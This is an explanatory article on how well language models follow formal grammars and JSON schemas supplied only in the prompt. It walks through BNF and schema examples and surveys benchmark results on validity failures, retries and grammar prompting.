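# Can language models follow a formal grammar given only in the prompt?

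## What does it mean to follow a grammar given in a prompt?

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, so a program can decide whether any given string belongs to it. Examples include programming languages, database query languages and JSON, the text format that web services commonly use to exchange data. Developers now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write in these languages because the text goes straight to another program, such as a calendar, a database or a robot's controller. That program will usually stop with an error if a bracket is missing, even though a person could still read the text.

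Some of these languages are very common in the text that models train on. Others are a company's own invention, and the only description the model gets is a set of rules in the prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. A model follows a grammar given in a prompt if it uses that description to produce only strings that the rules allow.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Li, Dong and colleagues explain in *XGrammar-2* (2026) that at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so every token has a probability above zero, including those that would break a grammar.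 No step checks whether the chosen token fits the grammar, and the model cannot remove a token once it has been picked.

The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The model learns the syntax of anything common in that text, but much less about a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one purpose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, point out that DSLs are specialised by definition, so the training text probably contained few or no examples of any particular one. They expect the notation for writing grammars to be more familiar to the model, since it appears in computer science textbooks.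 A model might therefore be able to interpret the rules of a language that its training text did not include.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. One common method is instruction tuning, which uses pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model learns to predict each token of the response from the instruction and the preceding response tokens (*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The training text can also follow a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

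In-context learning happens when someone uses a trained model. The model does a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, and its weights don't change. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of in-context learning. A prompt can bring out a capability the model already has, or it can supply new information that must override what the model would otherwise expect. A request for JSON mostly brings out an existing capability, while a newly invented language may require the model to override its expectations. For example, in one of the robot languages built for *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), a conditional statement starts with `when` and its body with `after`, where a programmer would expect `if` and `then`.

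### A calendar grammar, rule by rule

The usual way to define a formal language is with a context-free grammar. This is a set of production rules, each of which rewrites one symbol as a sequence of symbols. "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Terminals are the symbols that appear in the final string, and nonterminals are placeholders that a rule must still expand. The language consists of every string of terminals that the rules can produce from a starting symbol.

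Backus–Naur Form (BNF) and its extended version, EBNF, are the standard notations for such rules. Wang and colleagues give a small example for a calendar assistant, here with nonterminals in angle brackets:

```
<event>      ::= "CreateEvent(" <constraint> ")"
               | "QueryEvent(" <constraint> ")"
<constraint> ::= "(&" <constraint> <constraint> ")"
               | "(start_?" <date> <time>? ")"
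               | "(attendee_?" <attendee>* ")"
<date>       ::= "Wednesday" | "Monday"
<time>       ::= "NumberAM(" <number> ")"
               | "NumberPM(" <number> ")"
<number>     ::= ("0".."9")+
<attendee>   ::= "Bob" | "Carol" | "Jean"
               | "FindManager(" <attendee> ")"
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives. Outside the quotation marks, `?` makes an item optional, `*` allows any number of repetitions, including none, and `+` requires at least one. Spaces between symbols do not matter.

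Suppose a user wants a meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at three in the afternoon. Nine rewrites lead from the starting symbol to a command:

```
<event>
→ CreateEvent( <constraint> )
→ CreateEvent( (& <constraint> <constraint> ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? <date> <time>) <constraint> ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday <time>) <constraint> ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(<number>)) <constraint> ) )
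→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)) <constraint> ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)) (attendee_? <attendee>) ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)) (attendee_? FindManager(<attendee>)) ) )
→ CreateEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)) (attendee_? FindManager(Jean)) ) )
```

The `&` joins two constraints, one on the start time and one on who attends. Wang and colleagues print this command with one fewer pair of brackets, as `CreateEvent(& ...)`. Hardly any human reader would notice the difference, but read strictly, that version is invalid under their rules because every constraint must open with its own bracket.

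If the same command had `(attendee_? Jean's Manager)` at the end instead of `(attendee_? FindManager(Jean))`, the grammar would reject the whole command. Wang and colleagues use this error to illustrate a faulty prediction. The meaning is clear, and the phrase might be correct in another calendar language. But in this grammar, only another attendee or a closing bracket can follow `Jean`. An apostrophe is neither, and no rule produces the word `Manager` by itself.

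A command can be valid, meaning that the grammar accepts it, without making sense. For example, `CreateEvent( (start_? Monday NumberPM(99)) )` is valid because the rule for numbers permits any run of digits, even though 99 p.m. is not a real time. A valid command is semantically correct only if it also expresses what the user asked for.

In two of the rules, the symbol being defined also appears on the right-hand side. An attendee can be the manager of an attendee, so `FindManager(FindManager(Jean))` is legal, and so are calls nested ten levels deep. A few lines of grammar therefore define infinitely many commands, and whoever writes a command has to close every bracket in the right place.

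### The same idea in JSON Schema

For JSON, developers usually write the rules as a schema. JSON Schema is a notation for limits on a document, such as the type of each field, the length of a list or the pattern that a string must match, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *JSONSchemaBench*. This one describes an entity in a database:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
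    "id":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$"},
    "kind": {"type": "string", "enum": ["person", "place", "organization"]},
    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 40}
  },
  "required": ["id", "kind"]
}
```

The `enum` line is an enumeration: `kind` must be one of the three listed words. A note may have at most 40 characters, and a document may omit it, but `id` and `kind` must be there. The pattern for `id` demands one lower-case letter and then between 2 and 30 further characters, each a lower-case letter, a digit or an underscore. This document conforms:

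```json
{"id": "building_888_7th_avenue", "kind": "place", "note": "Street address"}
```

This one fails, because its identifier begins with a digit:

```json
{"id": "888_7th_avenue", "kind": "place", "note": "Street address"}
```

The pattern and both identifiers come from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), a study of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. One of the GPT-5.6 models produced `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name was a street address. This identifier preserves the name but is invalid. The task didn't specify how to repair such a name, so the model had to find a valid version itself.

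Other requirements cannot be expressed in a schema. Verma's documents include a count that must equal the number of entities in a list, and JSON Schema cannot express this rule. Verma put the requirement in the field's description and checked it with separate code.

### Stating, checking and enforcing the rules

The simplest way to get conforming output is to put the rules in the prompt. Verma's prompt contains the full schema and an instruction to return only JSON; a developer could likewise paste the calendar grammar above a user's request. With this prompt-only approach, nothing blocks invalid output as the model writes it. Clear instructions and good examples make the right format more likely but cannot formally guarantee it, as *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. There is no guarantee because the softmax step leaves some probability on every wrong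 token.

A developer can also check the finished output, using a parser for a grammar or a validator for a schema, and try again if it fails. The program appends the error message to the conversation and asks for another version. Verma allowed up to three further attempts. The system in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) sends back the user's command, the model's previous response, the parser's error message and the definition of the permitted action. Retrying takes time and extra model calls, and even the last attempt can fail.

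Constrained decoding uses software to block, at each step of generation, every token that would break the grammar. This ensures that the output has the right form, but not that it makes sense, so a meeting at 99 p.m. would pass.

Developers combine these methods. Verma observes that output still needs checking even with enforcement, because vendors support different parts of JSON Schema and because rules such as the matching count have to be tested in code. Prompting alone is the more informative test of what a model can do with a grammar, though, because retrying adds outside help and constrained decoding would produce valid strings even if the model understood none of the rules.

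### Three levels of success

An output can parse under the grammar and still be wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of correctness in RoboGrid, a simulated grid on which a robot moves, turns and picks up objects. At the first level, the output parses. At the second, running it also leaves the robot in the intended state. At the third, the output also has the intended structure, meaning that its syntax tree (a diagram of how its parts nest) is identical to that of the reference program. Each level includes the one before it, so the share of outputs that reach a level can never exceed the share that reach the previous one.

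The table applies the kinds of errors that Li and colleagues recorded to one instruction: repeat ((4 times 4) plus 3) times, turn left.

| Output | Parses | Intended effect | Intended structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run ((4 times 4) plus 3) iters { exec turn left end }` | no | no | no |
| `run ((4 * 4) * 3) iters { exec turn left end }` | yes | no | no |
| `run 19 iters { exec turn left end }` | yes | yes | no |
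| `run ((4 * 4) + 3) iters { exec turn left end }` | yes | yes | yes |

The top row copies the English words for the operators, which are not in this grammar. The second row uses the wrong operator, so the robot turns left 48 times and ends up facing the way it started. It should turn left 19 times and end up facing right. `run 19 iters` produces the intended behavior but replaces the expression with its result.

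That last case counts as an error because the prompt in RoboGrid requires the model to reproduce the nesting of the instructions exactly, though most users would be happy with `run 19 iters`. Checking structure is also useful because the test of effect compares only the final state, from one starting position, so a wrong program can pass by luck. For example, `run 3 iters` would pass too, since three left turns and nineteen end in the same direction.

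Published percentages measure different things, so a score of 60% could be good on one measure and poor on another. Verma counts only whether a document conforms to the grammar, not whether its contents are true. Wang and colleagues report how often a program matches the reference and, where they can, how often it gives the same result when run.

### Which kind of model the evidence describes

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, may behave quite differently from its post-trained version. *ContractBench* (2026) reports an extreme case in which all ten base models in the comparison scored 0% on its 33 tasks. Every task requires tool calls, which are structured requests a model uses to operate other software. The base models came from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5, Ministral-3 and Phi-4 families and had up to 72 billion weights. *ContractBench* concludes that compliance comes from post-training,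 not size.

The score of zero is partly due to the set-up, since base models have no chat template and no fixed format for tool calls. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested base models with a simple system prompt and a more forgiving parser. On one tool-calling benchmark, the average success of eight base models on a single attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6%, and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. So base models can do more of this work than a score of zero suggests. But the question here is whether the output keeps to an exact format, and a forgiving parser partly relaxes that requirement.

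Post-training may also make models worse at following prompts that conflict with their expectations. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on tasks that require this. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the pressure of training. The tasks largely involve things like predicting one person's opinions, so they are only weak evidence about grammars. But the training that makes a model follow instructions could also make it keep using familiar keywords when a prompt redefines them.

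Almost all measurements of how well models follow a grammar in the prompt come from post-trained models, so they reflect the combined effect of pre-training and post-training. When such a model fails on an unfamiliar format, we cannot tell from the score alone whether pre-training included too few examples or post-training made the model's existing tendencies harder to override.

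## How well do models keep to a JSON schema stated in the prompt?

Prompting alone should work best for JSON, since models see so much of it in training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported an early measurement and announced a feature that enforces a schema during decoding. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored less than 40%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93% without enforcement. OpenAI judged this still too unreliable for developers and added enforcement, which brought the score to 100%.

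### Nine models on a three-step task

The most detailed recent data come from Verma, who tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. To answer a question, each model identified the entities in it, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence score. Each of these three steps had its own schema and used the output of the step before. All nine models answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and six also answered questions from FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

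The prompt stated the schema and prohibited explanations and code fences (the lines of three backticks that mark off code in a chat). The nine models made 3,997 attempts, including up to three retries per step, and 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the failures, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how the other eight models performed.

First attempts, made before any error message, are the best measure of prompting alone. Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 (75.7%) were valid. The share rises to 85.8% if replies whose only fault was a code fence also count as valid. Haiku failed all 475 of its first attempts. Without Haiku, 90.5% of first attempts were valid, with code fences still counted as faults.

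The table gives results by model under the main schema. The first-attempt columns are the sums of Verma's counts for the three steps, and the failure rate also covers retries.

| Model | First attempts valid | Valid if harmless fences are forgiven | Failure rate, all attempts | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 96.3% | 3.5% | identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.7% | 95.7% | 4.1% | identifier pattern |
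| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 4.9% | length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4% | 94.4% | 5.3% | identifier pattern |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% | 88.1% | 13.6% | identifier pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 82.7% | 15.7% | length limit |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 81.0% | 16.0% | returning the schema |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0% | 89.4% | 21.4% | code fence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 54.9% | 66.1% | code fence |

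The top four models are too close to rank. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6 only because it put code fences around its JSON. Failure rates also depended on the questions. Opus 4.8 failed on 1.2% of attempts with HotpotQA and 10.9% with FinanceBench.

### Types of failure

Verma wrote a program that gives each failed attempt one label. If a reply begins with a fence, the program labels it a fence failure, even if it has other errors.

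| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | three backticks and the word `json` before the opening brace |
| Length limit broken | 263 | a note of 315 characters where the limit is 250 |
| Identifier breaks its pattern | 126 | `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit |
| Schema returned in place of data | 38 | an object with the keys `properties` and `required` |
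| Prose before the JSON | 9 | an introductory sentence |
| Word not on the permitted list | 8 | an entity type outside the five allowed |
| JSON does not parse | 1 | an empty reply |

Hardly any of these are errors in JSON syntax. The one parsing failure was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5, which apparently used up its 4,096-token limit before writing any text. A strict parser also rejects a reply wrapped in a code fence, but because of the backticks; Verma found no broken JSON inside the fences. Other evidence also indicates that brackets are not the main problem in short documents. In *LatentMD* (2026), which tests whether models close the blocks they open, every model's JSON parsed 100% of the time, even with five or more levels of nesting.

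Returning the schema was mainly a GPT-4o habit. At the answer step, 29 of its 70 first attempts came back as a description of an answer, in roughly this form:

```json
{"properties": {"answer": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 400}}, "required": ["answer"]}
```

This is legal JSON with the right field name in it, but it has no answer. None of the GPT-5.6 models made this mistake.

Identifiers failed for two reasons. In the HotpotQA runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, four of eight bad identifiers began with a digit, and the other four were longer than the 31 characters the pattern allows. Verma then reran both models with a looser pattern that permits a digit at the start. No identifier failed for that reason any more, but ten were too long. These numbers are small, but they show why Verma recommends stating a length limit separately from a pattern. When the pattern includes the length limit, a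 pattern error doesn't show whether the model broke that limit or another part of the pattern.

### Why models overrun a character limit

Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a length limit 18 times under the main schema, mostly by small amounts. Eight were notes of 251 to 315 characters (limit 250), and nine were answers of 417 to 500 characters (limit 400). When Verma rechecked the same stored outputs against a schema with much higher limits, all 18 passed, and the model's failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

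A character limit is harder to follow than a rule about brackets because the model can refer back to an open bracket in the text, but nothing in the text records how many characters a string has reached. Tokens also vary in length. A comma is one character, while a common word with the space before it might be eight. To stop at 250 characters, the model would need to add up the lengths of all the tokens so far and start to wrap up its sentence in time, since it can't go back and shorten it. The model probably closes the quotation mark when the sentence seems complete, even if the string has already reached 270 characters.

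Research on counting supports this explanation. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites a theoretical result that transformers, the neural networks behind these models, cannot count without limit if they have a fixed number of layers. It also cites experiments in which accuracy at counting letters rose from under 10% to 90–98% when the text was split into single characters and the model counted step by step. In the paper's own method, the model keeps count by writing countdown markers in the text as it goes. This does not work inside a JSON field because the markers would become part of the value.

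Models can aim for an approximate length. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), average response lengths stayed close to word limits of 50 to 200. Results were looser in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), where seven models that take images as well as text were told to write critiques of 30 to 60 words and averaged from 47.6 to 117.7. But a validator checks each output, not the average, and rejects a note that is even one character over the limit. Verma suggests measuring the typical length of a model's outputs before choosing the limit.

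### Errors inside code fences

Wrapping JSON in a code fence is a convention, and it is a failure only when the prompt forbids fences, as Verma's did, or when the receiving program can't handle them. One medical prompt in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) requires the model to begin and end its JSON with a fence.

Verma removed the fence from all 681 fenced replies, which takes a few lines of code, but only 48.0% then passed validation. Of the 354 that still failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke an identifier pattern and one lacked a required field. Of the two models that often used fences, Claude Sonnet 5 had 90.2% of its fenced replies pass once the fence was removed, compared with 45.3% for Haiku. After fence removal, 144 of Haiku's 166 first attempts at identifying entities were valid, but only 21 of 166 at gathering facts, where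 the schema limits the length of every fact and of a summary note.

Code fences alone can reduce a score to zero. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*When Correct Isn't Usable*, 2026) gave models school-level arithmetic problems and required a JSON object with a `reasoning` field and an `answer` field. They counted an output as a success only if it was valid and the answer was right. The table compares a minimal, hand-written format prompt with one that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised several times after looking at the failures.

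| Model | Minimal prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero because they wrapped every reply in a code fence. Inside the fences, 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct, so the clearer instructions in the revised prompt were enough to make nearly all of them count. Galeone and colleagues also report 0% for every model under a "naive" prompt, but that prompt never asked for JSON, so the result doesn't show whether the models can follow a format.

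Better prompt wording may reduce length violations less than it reduces code fences. Verma tried two other prompts on Haiku, one with emphatic warnings against fences and one with examples of right and wrong replies. The share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% under the original prompt to 33.9% with the warnings and 25.0% with the examples. Length violations, including those inside fences, fell from 37.8% to 30.2% with the warnings and 36.9% with the examples. The comparison is rough because Verma ran the new prompts later, on fewer questions.

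### Retrying with the error message

Retries succeeded in 679 of the 704 cases where the first attempt failed, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Seven of the nine models completed every run. By Verma's figures, Haiku completed only 142 of 166 runs even with retries, and it needed 9.36 attempts for each completed run, when a perfect run takes three.

After the first error message, 240 of Haiku's 475 second attempts were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no reply had a fence, and every failure was a broken length limit. All 24 runs that Haiku failed to complete ended this way. In each of them, the same field had been too long from the start, but the error message for a fenced reply reported only that the JSON could not be parsed. In 23 of the 24, Haiku therefore received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. Verma proposes removing the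 fence first and then reporting any errors in the JSON inside, but has not tested whether this helps. The study also has no retries without an error message, so it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of simply trying again.

GPT-4o mini had one incomplete run, partly because of a flaw in the experiment. The validator required the identifiers in the answer's list of supporting entities to match a pattern, but the prompt never stated this requirement. The missing instruction caused four failures, three of them in this run. The model didn't fix the problem even though the error messages included the pattern. Four failures are too few to affect the overall results.

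Other limitations of the study matter more. Verma alone wrote the schemas and the labelling program and checked the labels. The questions were the first 50 in HotpotQA and at most the first 30 in FinanceBench, and sampling settings differed between models. In a blind check of 100 failures, Verma's labels matched the program's only 69 times. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the validator had measured an overrun that Verma could not confirm, so most of the disagreement reflects how hard it is to judge length by eye. A different author would also have chosen different limits in the schemas, and the recheck of Sonnet 4.6's outputs shows how much that choice alone can change a failure rate.

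### Simpler and larger schemas

Models fail much less often when a schema specifies little beyond structure. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4's output conformed 99.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 97.9%. These averages give more weight to complex schemas. Most of the questions came from HotpotQA, as in Verma's study, where only 82.7% of Sonnet 4.6's first attempts were valid. Code fences can't explain the gap, because only one of Sonnet 4.6's 502 replies in Verma's runs had one. The schemas' rules are a more likely reason. Singh and colleagues' example schema fixes only field names, types and nesting, while 27 of Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures under Verma's main schema involved length limits, identifier patterns or lists of permitted words.

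Output that follows the schema can also contain wrong values. When Singh and colleagues checked values in text documents, only 83.0% of the best model's values matched the reference exactly. This test is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American".

Models often fail to produce valid output when the schema is much larger. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to extract data from 35 PDF documents. Only 107 of 210 attempts gave valid output. Another 22 attempts failed because the provider's system rejected the document as too long. Excluding those, 57% were valid.

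The rate of valid output depended heavily on the kind of document. For credit agreements, which needed 13 fields and about 900 tokens of output, all 40 attempts that the systems accepted were valid. For company financial reports, which needed 369 fields and about 24,400 tokens, none of the 42 attempts was valid. Deep nesting did not seem to cause the failures, since 27 of 30 attempts were valid for sports results nested six levels deep.

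The failures Ferguson and colleagues counted look quite different from Verma's. There were 41 empty replies, 31 with a comma before a closing brace, which JavaScript permits but JSON does not, and 9 that stopped partway through. Of the 31 comma errors, 20 were in the financial reports, so models that rarely make syntax errors in a short document can still make them in a very long one.

### Small models

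Models small enough to run on a phone or laptop are less dependable, and how often they fit the schema depends heavily on the task. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. With prompting alone, 61.5% of their outputs fitted the schema. The rate was 98.7% on puzzles about who holds an object after a series of swaps, but 33.0% on two-step arithmetic. On the arithmetic, 32.2% of outputs had the right answer, but only 3.3% had it in a JSON object that fitted the schema, so most of the correct answers were unusable.

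A richer schema was not necessarily harder for these models. Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn meeting requests into calendar objects with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 outputs fitted the schema, and 91.5% had the right details.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found somewhat higher rates of valid output with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The models succeeded on 11 to 14 of the 14 tasks, and the largest, Qwen3-4B, succeeded on all 14. Two of the others failed on a shop receipt because they wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"`, where the schema required a number. With only 14 tasks, one such error lowers a model's score by seven percentage points.

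The measured success rate can depend as much on the parser as on the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a parser that looked only for a JSON list could use 3 of 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The model had mixed its JSON with headings, written some answers as prose, or reached the 1,024-token limit. A more lenient parser recovered something usable from all 20, which helps a developer but doesn't mean the model followed the format.

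### Formats other than JSON

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 18 formats. Most models scored above 90% when they wrote JSON, CSV, YAML, HTML or Markdown from a description. All of the models did poorly on TOML (a format for configuration files), SVG (images), Mermaid (diagrams) and Vega (charts). The open-weight models averaged 8.58% on TOML.

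The *StructEval* scores measure more than whether the output is valid. For text formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on whether the required fields are present. For formats that produce a picture, 70% depends on whether the image looks right, so a low score for SVG may reflect poor drawing more than poor syntax. The sample prompts also name a format without explaining its rules, so the results show which formats models already know and only suggest how they would do with rules supplied in the prompt.

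Some TOML scores may also reflect errors in the special markers that the prompt required before and after the output, rather than in the format itself. When converting TOML to YAML, Phi-3-mini often added a stray vertical bar to the closing marker. Jiang and colleagues report that this lowered its score significantly.

*The Format Tax* (2026) reports how often six open-weight models produced valid output when they solved reasoning problems and answered in a set format with no enforcement. On average, 65.0% of outputs were valid in JSON, 60.7% in XML, 50.5% in LaTeX (used for typesetting mathematics) and 46.5% in Markdown. Markdown had the lowest rate even though it is extremely common online and in chatbot replies, so a format's familiarity can't be the only factor.

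How a format marks the end of a block may affect how well models follow it. JSON opens a block with one brace and closes it with a different one, while Python can open and close a string with the same triple quotation marks, and Markdown opens and closes a code block with the same backticks. In *LatentMD*, models often failed on Python strings that had to contain triple quotation marks, and made similar errors in Markdown. Larger models still made some of these errors.

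### The newest models

Many newer models return readable JSON almost every time. *EHR-Bench* (October 2026), a Chinese test of recruitment tasks, collected 872 replies from each model. The JSON was readable in 100% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.8% from Kimi K3 and 98.4% from Claude Opus 5. EHR-Bench's standard is easier to meet than Verma's because its parser accepts code fences and surrounding text and doesn't check length limits or patterns. Even so, only 34.2% of MiniMax-M3's replies passed. A simple text search found a clear verdict in all 872, so the model had done the task but failed on the format.

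Developers still sometimes rely on prompting because enforcement isn't available. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) enforced JSON for six of its seven models but relied on instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the Amazon interface it used had no setting for JSON output.

Results for prompting alone are hard to find for models released since September 2026. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna followed a schema in 20 of 20 replies, even when the prompt contradicted it. But OpenAI's system was enforcing the schema, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Luna would follow one stated only in the prompt.

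## Does a grammar in the prompt help a model write a specialised language?

A model can already write JSON, so a schema only adds limits. For a specialised language, the prompt may have to supply the notation as well. The simplest way is to include the whole grammar. In preliminary experiments in 2023, Wang and colleagues put the full grammar before a set of solved examples and told the model to use it, but saw no improvement. They give no figures for this test, but it led them to grammar prompting, a method in which the model first writes out the few rules it predicts the program will need and then writes the program.

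### How grammar prompting works

Grammar prompting adds a small grammar to each solved example in the prompt, between the request and the correct program. A parser builds each small grammar automatically by analysing the example program with the full grammar and keeping only the rules that the program uses.

Take the calendar grammar from earlier and the request "find the meeting on Wednesday with Bob and Carol". The correct program is `QueryEvent( (& (start_? Wednesday) (attendee_? Bob Carol) ) )`, and its small grammar looks like this:

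```
<event>      ::= "QueryEvent(" <constraint> ")"
<constraint> ::= "(&" <constraint> <constraint> ")"
               | "(start_?" <date> ")"
               | "(attendee_?" <attendee> <attendee> ")"
<date>       ::= "Wednesday"
<attendee>   ::= "Bob" | "Carol"
```

The small grammar leaves out `CreateEvent`, `Monday`, `Jean`, `FindManager` and everything about times of day. It also requires exactly two attendees, because the program has two, while the full grammar allows any number.

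Wang and colleagues call this a minimal specialised grammar. Write G for the full grammar, y for the program and L(G) for the set of strings that G allows. The minimal specialised grammar G[y] is a subset of the rules of G that meets two conditions:

- y ∈ L(G[y]), so the small grammar can produce the program.
- y ∉ L(G[y] \ {r}) for every rule r in G[y], so the grammar can no longer produce the program if it loses any one rule.

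Each alternative counts as a separate rule here. `"Carol"` has to stay because the program contains that name. The full calendar grammar fails the second condition because it could still produce the program without `"Monday"`.

At test time, the model receives the examples and a new request, and continues the pattern. For "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM", it should first write a grammar containing `CreateEvent`, `Wednesday`, `NumberPM(3)`, `FindManager` and `Jean`, and then write the program. If x is the request, the two steps are:

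```
Ĝ = argmax P(G′ | x, examples)      over all G′ ⊆ G
ŷ = argmax P(y | Ĝ, x, examples)    over all y ∈ L(Ĝ)
```

The model first picks the most probable small grammar for the request, then the most probable program given that grammar. Unless software prevents it, the model can put a rule in the small grammar that isn't in the full grammar, or write a program that the small grammar forbids.

Real grammars are much larger than the calendar example. In the talk *Large Language Models & Symbolic Structures*, Wang's co-author Kim shows part of the grammar for SMCalFlow, a set of calendar requests. The first three rules have 29 alternatives in total, and the small grammar for "Invite my boss and his team to a party tomorrow" keeps six of them. The whole SMCalFlow grammar takes up about 4,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the prompt. They included the full grammar for three languages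 where it was shorter, because it helped a little when the examples also had small grammars.

### Results with Codex

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and three sets of requests. GeoQuery contains questions about US geography, SMCalFlow calendar requests, and Overnight-Blocks questions about a set of toy blocks. The prompt included 32 examples for GeoQuery and Overnight-Blocks and 16 for SMCalFlow. The tests had 280 requests for GeoQuery, 399 for Overnight-Blocks and 360 for SMCalFlow. In the table, "program" is the percentage of outputs that match the reference program and "result" is the percentage that give the same result when run.

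| Method | GeoQuery program | GeoQuery result | SMCalFlow program | Overnight program | Overnight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 60.7 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 29.3 | 54.7 |
| Examples only, full grammar enforced | 61.1 | 81.8 | 49.2 | 29.3 | 54.7 |
| Grammar prompting | 67.1 | 87.5 | 50.8 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Grammar prompting, both steps enforced | 69.6 | 88.9 | 52.4 | 37.6 | 60.9 |
| Perfect small grammar supplied | 95.7 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 94.2 |

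Grammar prompting without enforcement raised program accuracy by four to six percentage points. On GeoQuery, that is 18 more correct programs out of 280. The gain is real but modest, and much smaller than the gain from a perfect small grammar.

### Choosing the right rules

Wang and colleagues also parsed the correct answer and gave Codex the small grammar that this produced. Researchers call this an oracle grammar because it depends on the correct answer, which nobody would have in practice. With the oracle grammar, the share of GeoQuery programs that didn't match the reference fell from 32.9% to 4.3%, and the share that gave a wrong result fell from 12.5% to 3.9%.

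An example shows how much the oracle gives away. For the question "how many major cities are in arizona?", the paper prints this small grammar, here with nonterminals in angle brackets:

```
<query>       ::= "answer(" <answer_type> ")"
<answer_type> ::= <num>
<num>         ::= "count(" <city> ")"
<city>        ::= "major(" <city> ")"
                | "city(" <city> ")"
                | "loc_2(" <state> ")"
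<state>       ::= "stateid('" <STATENAME> "')"
<STATENAME>   ::= "arizona"
```

The program is `answer(count(major(city(loc_2(stateid('arizona'))))))`. If a program uses each of these rules once, the grammar already determines that it counts major cities in Arizona, and the only remaining choice is whether `major` goes outside or inside `city`.

So most of Codex's errors on GeoQuery came from picking the wrong rules. If the predicted grammar leaves out `major`, for instance, a program that follows it can't be right. Given the right rules, Codex nearly always combined them correctly.

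A perfect small grammar narrows down the program less in Overnight-Blocks, because a single nonterminal, `list_value`, appears on both sides of most rules, so the same pieces can fit together in many ways. Even with this oracle grammar, only 73.9% of programs matched the reference. But 94.2% gave the right result, so many of the mismatches were harmless variations.

### Why enforcement added so little

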